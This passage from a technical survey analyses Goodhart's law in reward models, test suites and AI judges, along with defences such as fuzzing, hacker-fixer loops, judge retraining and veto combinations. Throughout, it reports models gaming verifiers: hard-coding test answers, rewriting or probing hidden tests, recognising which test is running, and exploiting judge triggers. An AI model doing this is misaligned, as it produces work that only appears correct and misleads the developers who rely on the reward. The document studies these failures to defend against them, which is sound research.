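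- In causal Goodhart, the regulator acts on the system to raise the proxy, and the action breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's makes the proxy misleading.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, illustrates the regressional form with a coach who picks basketball players by height and gets a team that plays less well than you would expect from its height. Its example of the causal form is someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain, confusing an effect with a cause. The essay suggests that as optimisation increases, the forms tend to appear in roughly the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

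### Selecting for luck

Let X be the true reward of an output, Z an independent error and X̂ = X + Z the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues give the expected true reward of an output whose proxy reward is x̂:

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is exact if X and Z are both normally distributed, and approximately true if X is normal and Z stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real quality. Suppose both averages are 0, the variance of X is 1 and the variance of Z is 0.25, so the fraction is 0.8. An output with a score of 3 then has an expected true reward of 2.4, and one with a score of 5 has an expected true reward of 4. The shortfall grows from 0.6 to 1, but the expected true reward keeps rising.

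The fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind can't make the true reward fall, however large the noise is. If the error has 99 times the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 0.01, and a higher score still means a slightly better output on average. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so they concluded that either the noise in their reward models violated the formula's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law applied.

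A wrong program can pass a test suite by luck if the tests happen to leave out the inputs it fails on. A program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs passes three random tests 73% of the time. When it does, its measured accuracy is 100% and its true accuracy is 90%, so luck has added 10 percentage points. Manheim and Garrabrant represent stronger optimisation by raising the threshold that the proxy must reach, but a test suite's threshold can't rise above passing every test, however many programs a developer samples. Regressional Goodhart therefore explains why some passing programs are wrong and why, on a single task, their share of passing programs stays the same as the number of samples grows.

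### When noise alone makes the true reward fall

A reward model's score may have no such ceiling, in which case the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. An error is "heavy-tailed" if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law, in which the probability falls like 1/x³ or some other power of x, is heavy-tailed.

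Suppose output quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A verifier scores 99% of outputs exactly right. It overrates the other 1% by at least 1, regardless of their quality, and the chance that such an error exceeds x is 1/x³. The table gives the average quality of outputs that score above various thresholds.

| Score required | Average quality without errors | Average quality with heavy-tailed errors |
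|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.37 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 6.16 | 0.58 |

As the threshold rises from 3 to 6, the quality of selected outputs falls from 2.45 to 0.58, even though the errors are independent of quality. An output can quite easily reach a score of 2 on quality alone. Only about one output in a billion is good enough to reach 6 that way, but about one overrated output in 216 has an error of more than 6. At high thresholds, almost every selected output is therefore an ordinary one with a very large error.

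El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when this happens. In one of their cases, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution. Once the threshold exceeds 1, every output needs some error to reach it. Raising the threshold further reduces each output's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad outputs among those that pass stays the same. The true reward levels off, which they call weak Goodhart.

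With a power-law error, the advantage of good outputs shrinks as the required score rises. To score 2, an output of quality 1 needs an error of 1 and an output of quality 0 needs an error of 2. If the chance of an error exceeding x falls like 1/x^2.5, the better output is 5.7 times as likely to succeed. To score 11, they need errors of 10 and 11, and the better output is only 1.27 times as likely to succeed. The average quality of the selected outputs rises at first, then falls towards that of unselected outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart.

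They also offer a rough rule for such errors. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% of outputs may do harm. Safely selecting the top 1%, which is about as selective as best-of-100, requires a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule assumes that quality has an upper limit. In one of their examples where quality also followed a power law, the decline began only at around one output in 4 million, compared with one in 256 under the rule.

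Training with a KL penalty doesn't remove the danger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point. It can do this by very occasionally producing extremely overrated outputs. Suppose the chance that an output's reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. A model that produces rewards above 1,000 once in every thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves almost as before, raises its average reward by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. If the high rewards come from errors, the true reward hardly changes.

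The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit.

### Light tails and a fall in true reward

Existing reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, but a search for high-scoring strings found none with extreme scores. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, and a stronger search might have found larger errors.

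They prove that if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the true reward can rise indefinitely as the KL penalty shrinks. To explain why the true reward instead fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, they propose that errors depend on quality, and they give an example. Quality again has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier makes no mistakes on outputs with quality above 1 or below −1, but for those in between it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality.

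An excellent output scores 6 about once in a billion draws. A middling output of quality 0 needs an error of 6, or three standard deviations, which occurs about once in 740 draws. High scores therefore come almost entirely from middling outputs. The average quality of selected outputs falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.32 at a threshold of 4. At much higher thresholds it slowly rises again towards a limit of 1, because the better middling outputs need slightly smaller errors. Kwa and colleagues overlook this effect and give the limit as zero. A judge that reliably recognises very good and very bad answers but is erratic about the rest might have this weakness.

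*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence between quality and error more generally. If the two have a joint normal distribution and quality has the larger variance, the true reward keeps rising under selection, whatever their correlation. No joint normal distribution can make the true reward rise and then fall, because under any such distribution the expected true reward is a straight-line function of the proxy. The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves therefore requires a more complicated distribution.

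In a second case, the largest errors tend to accompany the worst outputs. The errors follow a power law overall, and quality falls towards its minimum of zero roughly as

(η/m)^(b−1),

where m is the required score, η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10η, this is 0.01 for b = 3 but 0.0001 for b = 5. So quality falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the results that assume independence. Knowing how large a reward model's errors can get is not enough to predict the damage. A developer also has to know which outputs receive them.

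A pass-or-fail score can only be 0 or 1, so optimization can't push it to extreme values. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But bounding the reward doesn't limit the harm. They give the example of a trading agent whose reward ignores profits and losses beyond some size, so it has no reason to avoid ruin. Similarly, a program that passes every test and later deletes a customer's database still scores 1.

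### Leaving the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds of extremal Goodhart. In the first, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough for the cases people had observed. In the second, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes, as with an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

The reward model that gave 0.4 points for every hundred words had a problem of the first kind, because its rule worked only for answers of ordinary length. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example, and report seeing optimised models in other experiments write very long answers when short ones would have been better. This form is hard to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* points out that weak optimisation may give no sign of trouble, because the outputs are still in the range where the proxy works.

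For a test suite, the familiar range is programs written by people trying to solve the task, which is the range the competent programmer hypothesis describes. GenProg's patches fell outside it. A reward model can give outputs higher scores for leaving the familiar range. A test suite doesn't penalise a program that only stores the expected answers, but it doesn't score that program above a real sorting function either. Optimisation moves towards such programs when they are easier to produce than correct ones, as they were for many of the logic puzzles that Helff and colleagues used.

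### What α and β might measure

Gao and colleagues suggest that the two coefficients in their best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), correspond mainly to different forms of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. The difference between the slope of that line and α would measure regressional Goodhart, and β would mostly measure extremal Goodhart.

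If α = 1 and β = 0.25, as before, and the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d, then at d = 2 the proxy score is 3 and the true gain is 1. Half of this shortfall of 2 is regressional and half is extremal. At d = 4, the proxy score is 6 and the true gain is zero. Of this shortfall of 6, 2 points are regressional and 4 are extremal.

One result fits this reading. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while β fell steadily as the model got larger. Larger models may extrapolate better to unfamiliar outputs, which would reduce extremal error. But this is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, and Gao and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly. They also expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in these curves, so the gap in slope may include both. And the examples from Kwa and colleagues show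 that errors spread unevenly across ordinary outputs can cause a decline, even without unfamiliar outputs.

### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best argument that an omission can do active harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but an AI system receives a proxy that depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the system can increase one only by reducing another.

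They illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers put only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. The table shows how the four values change as the system optimises the proxy. The starting values are invented, and no value can fall below zero.

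| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because revenue and engagement started too low. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy removes more true value than it adds, and the true value ends below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

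They prove that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. The loss can be arbitrarily large if, in addition, an omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

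The harm in this argument comes from what the proxy leaves out, not from a mistaken judgement, since the proxy measures revenue and engagement perfectly. Similarly, if a developer rewards programs for speed but never tests their security, removing checks against malicious input raises the reward because those checks take time. The factual summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' paper, which left out numbers, may be a real example, since the reward gave no credit for usefulness.

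The proof assumes that more of a measured attribute always means more reward, and a pass-or-fail score breaks that assumption. Once a program passes every test, sacrificing its security can't raise the reward. Sacrificing an omitted attribute helps only while the program is failing a test that the sacrifice would help it pass. For example, once GenProg had removed libtiff's overflow check, the failing test passed, and removing anything else would not have raised the score.

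Each task's reward is 0 or 1, but training over many tasks raises the average, which can keep rising until the model passes everything. Until then, training can keep favoring changes that help the model pass more tasks, even if they worsen qualities the tests don't measure. Many of those qualities don't conflict with passing, however. Handling the empty list in a merge sort takes one extra condition, and a model that learns to write better algorithms will often get untested inputs right too. That may be one reason why Zhang's small models didn't get worse when they trained on weak tests.

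Gao and colleagues suggest that extremal Goodhart can also mean that a reward model fails to depend on something relevant, and they note that this resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting. If they are right, part of the decline in their curves comes from what the reward model leaves out. For example, a reward model whose training data contained no padded answers hasn't learned to penalise padding, and we could equally well call this a missing check or a wrong judgement.

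### Producing the effect without the cause

A correct sorting function passes the tests because it is correct. Passing is therefore good evidence of correctness, as long as few other things cause a function to pass. But a programmer can also make an incorrect function pass by having it recognise the three test inputs and return the stored answers.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the purest version of this "metric manipulation", in which the regulator sets the proxy directly and changes nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. An agent does the same when it replaces a test suite with one that always reports a pass. The agent may fully understand how correctness normally leads to a pass, because causal Goodhart happens when the action itself destroys that relationship and doesn't depend on noise or a mistaken theory.

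"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" reserves the causal form for interventions. Someone who only selects among existing cases can suffer regressional or extremal effects but not causal ones. By this definition, best-of-n over honest programs isn't causal Goodhart, however many samples the developer draws, because sampling doesn't change the process that writes the programs, and correctness is still the main reason they pass. Training can be causal because it does change that process.

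Length plays a similar role in reward models. Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. If a developer picks the longer of two ordinary answers, that answer is probably more informative. But if a model learns to add a hundred words of padding, its answer gets longer without becoming more informative, and it still gains 0.4 points under the earlier rule.

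This suggests that we can recognise the causal form by changing the suspected feature and leaving the content alone. The rewording experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe did roughly that. If the new wording preserved the model's reasoning, the lost reward had come from the old wording.

### Does adversarial Goodhart need an adversary?

So far, "adversarial error" has meant any mistaken judgement that an optimiser can find and reproduce. Adversarial Goodhart may be narrower. *Embedded Agency* defines it by agents that make a proxy worse by "intelligently manipulating it", and Manheim and Garrabrant require an agent with goals of its own. Zhao and colleagues trained a model that learned to answer almost every question with "Thought Process:", and it is unclear whether this model meets either definition. Training sampled many outputs and reinforced those that the judge approved. Nothing in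 the results suggests that the model represented what the judge was or why it approved those outputs.

On the narrow reading, that was extremal Goodhart, because training pushed the model towards responses unlike ordinary answers, where the judge's verdicts were unreliable. Calling every such case adversarial would make the extremal form almost redundant, since any strong enough search can reach the region where a proxy fails.

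The broad reading has support in the same works. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large enough space is bound to find adversarial strategies, so a developer can face an adversary without intending to create one. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cobra effects, named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In these cases, the regulator's incentive adds the proxy to whatever the agent already wanted. Reinforcement learning does something similar when it rewards a model for satisfying a verifier, though it is debatable whether a small language model wants anything.

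Part of the disagreement goes away once we notice that "adversarial" identifies who is responsible for a failure, while the other three terms describe how the proxy fails. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that an adversarial agent does its damage through those other forms, by exploiting noise, pushing the system to extremes or intervening in its causes. We can therefore classify the "Thought Process:" responses as extremal without deciding whether the model was an adversary.

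The narrow sense still matters for prediction. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in 2022 because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that are. A blind search produces visible signs along the way, such as responses that shrink to a few words. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that understands when people are checking its work has a reason to behave well until they stop. Tests under weak optimisation would therefore reveal little about such an agent.

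Some current agents seem to reason about their verifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about METR's hidden tests, and GPT-5 and o3 wrote code that recognised which test was running. Rajan's attacker studied the logs of its failures, though Rajan had asked it to attack. All of these cases involve test suites. The evidence for learned judges is less direct. Models trained against reasoning judges have also fooled a stronger judge, but that doesn't show that they anticipated its mistakes. The clearest examples of adversarial Goodhart in the narrow sense therefore come from test suites, whose errors people tend to call passive.

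These agents also don't fit the order in which *Embedded Agency* predicts the forms will appear. Wu and Tang's models began rewriting their tests within the first ten steps, so the causal form can appear very early when a model has permission to edit its tests.

### The forms in each case

The table applies the four forms to missing checks and wrong judgements. Manheim and Garrabrant did not write about test suites or judges, so the assignments are an interpretation, and several cases could fit more than one form. Which forms apply depends more on how the model reaches the error (the columns) than on which failure caused it (the rows). When a model reaches an error by chance, the regressional form is most of the explanation for both failures. Once optimisation steers outputs towards the error, the other forms also apply to both.

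| | Reached by chance | Reached by search |
|---|---|---|
| A check is missing | ChatGPT's program returns shared elements in the wrong order, and HumanEval's tests happen not to reveal it. Regressional. | Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes a task with a look-up table of the 16 queries in the tests. Causal and extremal, and adversarial because the model was attacking the tests. |
| A judgement is wrong | A judge accepts a wrong maths solution because its reasoning is consistent after an early slip. Mainly regressional, but extremal if such solutions are unlike those the judge handles well. | Qwen2.5-7B learns to answer "Thought Process:" because its judge approves. Extremal, and adversarial only on the broad reading. |

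## Why the two failures need different repairs

A missing check and a wrong judgement can do much the same damage once optimisation exploits them, but repairing one may do nothing to fix the other. The clearest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' work on rubrics, where both failures occurred within a single reward.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO in four runs on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In two runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In the other two it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and was not used in training.

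Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

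Replacing the judge therefore removed most of the wrong verdicts. The researchers then compared the medical model from the strong-judge run with the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without one. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

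This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and omission fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even a judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will reward a long answer that mentions everything and gets some of it wrong.

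Overall quality still declined with the better judge, but less than half as much as with the weak judge in medicine and about a fifth as much in science. Fixing the remaining decline probably requires a different rubric, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a corrected one. They also ran each configuration only once, and their panel may share errors with the judges it was checking.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model isn't always optimising for the same rubric. Dropout may make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that the original rubric lacks.

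### Adding the missing checks

Adding a test with the right expected result makes the verifier reject every program that fails it. Once the sorting suite includes an empty list, a merge sort that crashes on empty lists can't pass, whichever model writes it. The test will keep rejecting programs with this fault however much the model's outputs change, so the repair is permanent for that behaviour as long as the test stays in the suite and the model can't alter it. The repair doesn't cover behaviour that the suite still leaves untested.

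Developers can find out where tests are most needed before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang showed that auditing 16 sampled programs per task predicts which MBPP suites will reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of those false positives.

Writing good tests is harder than finding out where they are needed. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the known correct patch. If each new test independently has a 38.1% chance of being sound, a developer who adds three without checking them has only about a 6% chance that all three are sound. With defective tests, the suite would accept fewer wrong programs mainly because it rejected more programs overall, including correct ones.

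Running each new test on a known correct solution catches this sort of defect cheaply. Rajan's repair loop, which tested its changes in a container, fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. But this check confirms only that one correct program passes. It can't detect a test that depends on a function name or method other correct programs don't use, which was the most common fault OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

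### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see where it goes wrong. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to verifiers for arithmetic answers, short programs and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). Ray wrote a version of each verifier with deliberate bugs and a strict version without them, then generated wrong outputs designed to be accepted. Some mention the right number early but give a different final answer.

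The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none, but Ray designed both the bugs and the strict versions, so that result is weak evidence about errors that nobody planned.

For programs, the false positive rate fell from 55% to 26% when the verifier stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more strictly eliminated the remaining false positives. A developer who knew in advance which checks reduced the rate could skip the others.

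Ray also fuzzed existing software. A popular answer checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 right ones, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100, compared with 10 for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, couldn't parse any of the 80 wrong tool calls, so it rejected them all. Developers therefore need to count parsing failures separately from rejections and include plenty of right answers in the test.

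All of this ran on an ordinary computer before any training. But fuzzing finds only the kinds of error that somebody thought to generate, and "strict" means strict by the standards of whoever wrote the reference checker.

### Letting one model attack and another repair

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three AI agents to find and close gaps that nobody has thought of. A "hacker" tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. A "fixer" changes the verifier to block whatever worked. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, and the change stands only if the solver still passes. The hacker then attacks the new version, and the cycle continues until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

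The first test was on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. The loop used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, and let the hacker read the verifier's code. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the resulting verifier. The stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to zero without hints, and from 62% to zero when it was given descriptions of published exploits.

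The repaired verifier also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that didn't submit code in the standard way shown in the task's instructions, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. A further repair relaxed the excessive checks, and the final verifier accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts while still blocking all the attacks. But when the researchers applied the same relaxation to the version from round 5, the success rate of attacks without hints rose from 0% to 61%. Overly strict repairs give people a reason to loosen them, which can let attacks through again.

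On Terminal Bench, whose tasks vary much more, an LLM solver checked every change. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on known exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, an added test blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that made a legitimate change to a statistical model. Tests can't close some gaps. For example, one task requires securely erasing a file, which looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

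*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by first moving the verifier into a separate environment that receives only the agent's finished output. This prevents much of the tampering that extra test inputs can't. The researchers also replayed known honest solutions after every change. The table shows the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with GPT-5.6-Luna repairing the verifiers and the stronger Claude Opus 5 attacking them.

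| State of the verifier | Successful attacks without hints | Successful attacks when the attacker can read the verifier | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

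Later rounds still helped, but much less than the first two. After 15 rounds, an attacker that could read the verifier still succeeded more than half the time. Without the checks on each repair, the attacker's success rate was slightly lower, at 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made one unchecked repair, the attacker succeeded 72.5% of the time, presumably because some weaknesses appear only after others are fixed.

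These experiments measure deliberate attacks. They show that search can strengthen a rule-based verifier, but neither team trained a model against the repaired verifiers, so the results don't show how much a model would still exploit them during training.

### Retraining a judge

A developer can change a judge's verdicts by rewriting its instructions or training it on more examples. Unlike adding a test, neither change guarantees the verdict on even a slightly different output, and either may alter verdicts on other outputs. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a maths verifier, it became more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with empty symbols.

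Training on errors found by search reduces the problem. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for trigger texts among a judge's own likely words, then trained judges on what they found. Each judge was trained on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers to accept, and the rest included trigger texts and realistic wrong answers to reject.

For a judge called Omni-Judge, the variety of triggers in the training sample mattered more than their number. Training on a random sample left its false positive rate on unfamiliar triggers at 32%, no better than before. When the sample covered nine kinds of trigger evenly, the rate fell to 10%, and it was 12.3% on 3,954 strings from a new search. A judge based on Qwen3-30B did equally well with either kind of sample.

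Li and colleagues also trained models against the Qwen3-30B judge, with ten runs for each version of the judge on each dataset. Five runs on MATH and three on GSM8K collapsed with the original judge, but none collapsed with the retrained one. Gupta and Joshi report that the mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less steeply, from 168 to 40, so the runs that collapsed probably account for much of the drop in the mean.

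This is some of the best evidence that a repaired judge can survive training, because most defences of this kind have been tested only against a fixed list of attacks. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found triggers that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Training involves a lot of searching. If a model produces a trigger once in 10,000 outputs, it will produce it about 500 times in a run of 5 million outputs, even before reward makes it more common.

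Another approach is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, that is, on what the model in training now produces. Annotators who had never seen a 1,000-word answer would then see many, and could mark down the padded ones. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each, every round contributes

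(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which exceeds the gain from a single round by βd log k. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single round to d = 20 gives a gain of about 5, close to the most that one reward model can provide. Two rounds over the same distance give about 8.5 and four give about 12.

The prediction assumes that the distances add together across rounds and that the coefficients stay the same in every round, which presumably means collecting a similar amount of new preference data each time. Taken literally, the formula predicts another 3.5 points for every doubling of the number of rounds, without limit. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The formula also leaves α unchanged, so retraining wouldn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes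 from simple noise.

Stopping training early and penalising KL divergence both keep the model from changing enough to exploit the judge's errors, but they don't correct those errors. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward may still be rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This drop in probability shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it.

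In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end, so it didn't indicate that those scores had peaked. But the gap tracks progress towards the rubric, so it probably can't be used to detect harm to qualities that the rubric omits.

A fixed learned verifier tends to need repeated repair because each repair is fitted to a sample of outputs, and further training moves the model's outputs away from that sample. Test suites can also need many rounds of repair, as the Terminal Bench results show, but every sound test from an earlier round still works in later ones.

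### Combining tests with a judge

Test suites and judges fail in different ways, so it seems natural to use both. Adding a judge to a test-based reward could also introduce the judge's weaknesses, depending on how the developer combines the two verdicts.

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are right, and a test suite accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. A judge accepts 95% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, whether or not they pass the tests. The last column of the table shows what happens if the model learns to make the judge accept every wrong output, while the share of right outputs and the suite's error rate stay the same.

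| Output earns the reward if | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision | Precision once the model can always fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes the tests | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| It passes the tests and the judge approves | 1.5% | 94% | 83% |
| It passes the tests or the judge approves | 33.5% | 43% | 20% |

The objection holds for the last arrangement, which Huang and colleagues used. They had a fine-tuned verifier recheck answers that their rules had rejected, and training collapsed once the model learned to exploit the verifier.

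A judge that can only veto can't let in anything the tests would have kept out, because every rewarded output must also pass the tests. It can still reject correct work. It also pushes training toward wrong programs that look innocent over those that look suspicious, and people may find the surviving exploits harder to notice too. The veto is therefore safer than the objection suggests, but its benefit may shrink as training continues.

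*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a veto in practice. The developers ran each submitted patch in a separate environment and removed traces of the reference solution from the code the model could see. If a patch passed the tests, a model-based judge examined both the patch and the verifier. Any patch the judge classed as a successful hack received no reward.

The developers also used judges that did not set individual rewards. Some checked whether tasks the model never solved were hard or broken. Others checked whether successful patches had exploited gaps in the tests and whether hidden tests imposed unsupported requirements. The model gains nothing directly by fooling such a judge, so the judge's errors are less likely to grow during training. The judge's findings help developers decide which tests to write, and those tests supply the reward.

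Gupta and Joshi describe another way to limit a learned verifier's influence. Researchers consulted a step-by-step reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed the ordinary check. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the same model supplied the whole reward. But the evidence for such defences is thin, because only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

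### Finding out which repair is needed

A developer can't reliably tell which repair is needed from the kind of verifier, because a model may exploit a test suite but not a judge's errors. A better guide is how the false positives change as optimisation pressure increases. Measuring this requires a stricter check that is not used in training, such as a much larger test suite, a panel of judges from other model families, or careful human review.

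The developer saves the model at several points in training, or chooses several values of n for best-of-n. At each checkpoint or value of n, the model answers the same questions, and both checks grade its answers. The main measure is the share of accepted answers that the stricter check rejects. The developer should also calculate this share separately for easy and hard tasks, based on how often the untrained model solved them, and read a sample of the false positives to see what they have in common.

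| What happens to the false positives | Likely explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Their share stays flat | The errors are random or specific to single tasks | Add tests where the suite is weakest, and continue training |
| Their share rises overall but stays flat within each difficulty group | Hard tasks supply more of the accepted answers than before | Strengthen the tests for hard tasks, or limit the number of attempts |
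| Their share rises within groups, and many have a feature in common | The model is exploiting a trigger | Stop training, then add a check that closes the gap, or retrain the judge and search it again |

To confirm a suspected trigger, the developer can remove or reword it and have the training verifier grade the answer again. For tasks with suitable structure, a check like Helff and colleagues' renaming test does this automatically. A rising share with no visible trigger still deserves attention, because a model that learns to guess slightly too high may not use any telltale phrase.

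Small samples can hide a real rise in the share of accepted answers that are false positives. If that share is 15%, and the developer checks 500 independent accepted answers on each of two occasions, chance will often produce a difference of up to about 4.4 percentage points. With 2,000 answers each time, that margin drops to about 2.2 percentage points. Several answers to the same question provide less information than answers to different questions, because they tend to share mistakes.

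*Rubric Dropout* includes a version of this procedure for rubrics. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to questions unlike those used in training. The researchers record the fraction of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects. They also track the training reward, so that they don't mistake a repair that merely slows learning for one that prevents exploitation. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

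The stricter check will make mistakes too. In Zhang's experiment, only about half the programs that failed the longer test suite were wrong, so someone has to examine a sample of the disagreements. The two checks may also miss the same errors. A panel that used the rubric would have rated the strong-judge run of Mahmoud and colleagues a success, and only the panel without the rubric revealed the decline. At least one check should therefore be independent of the tests or instructions that supply the reward.

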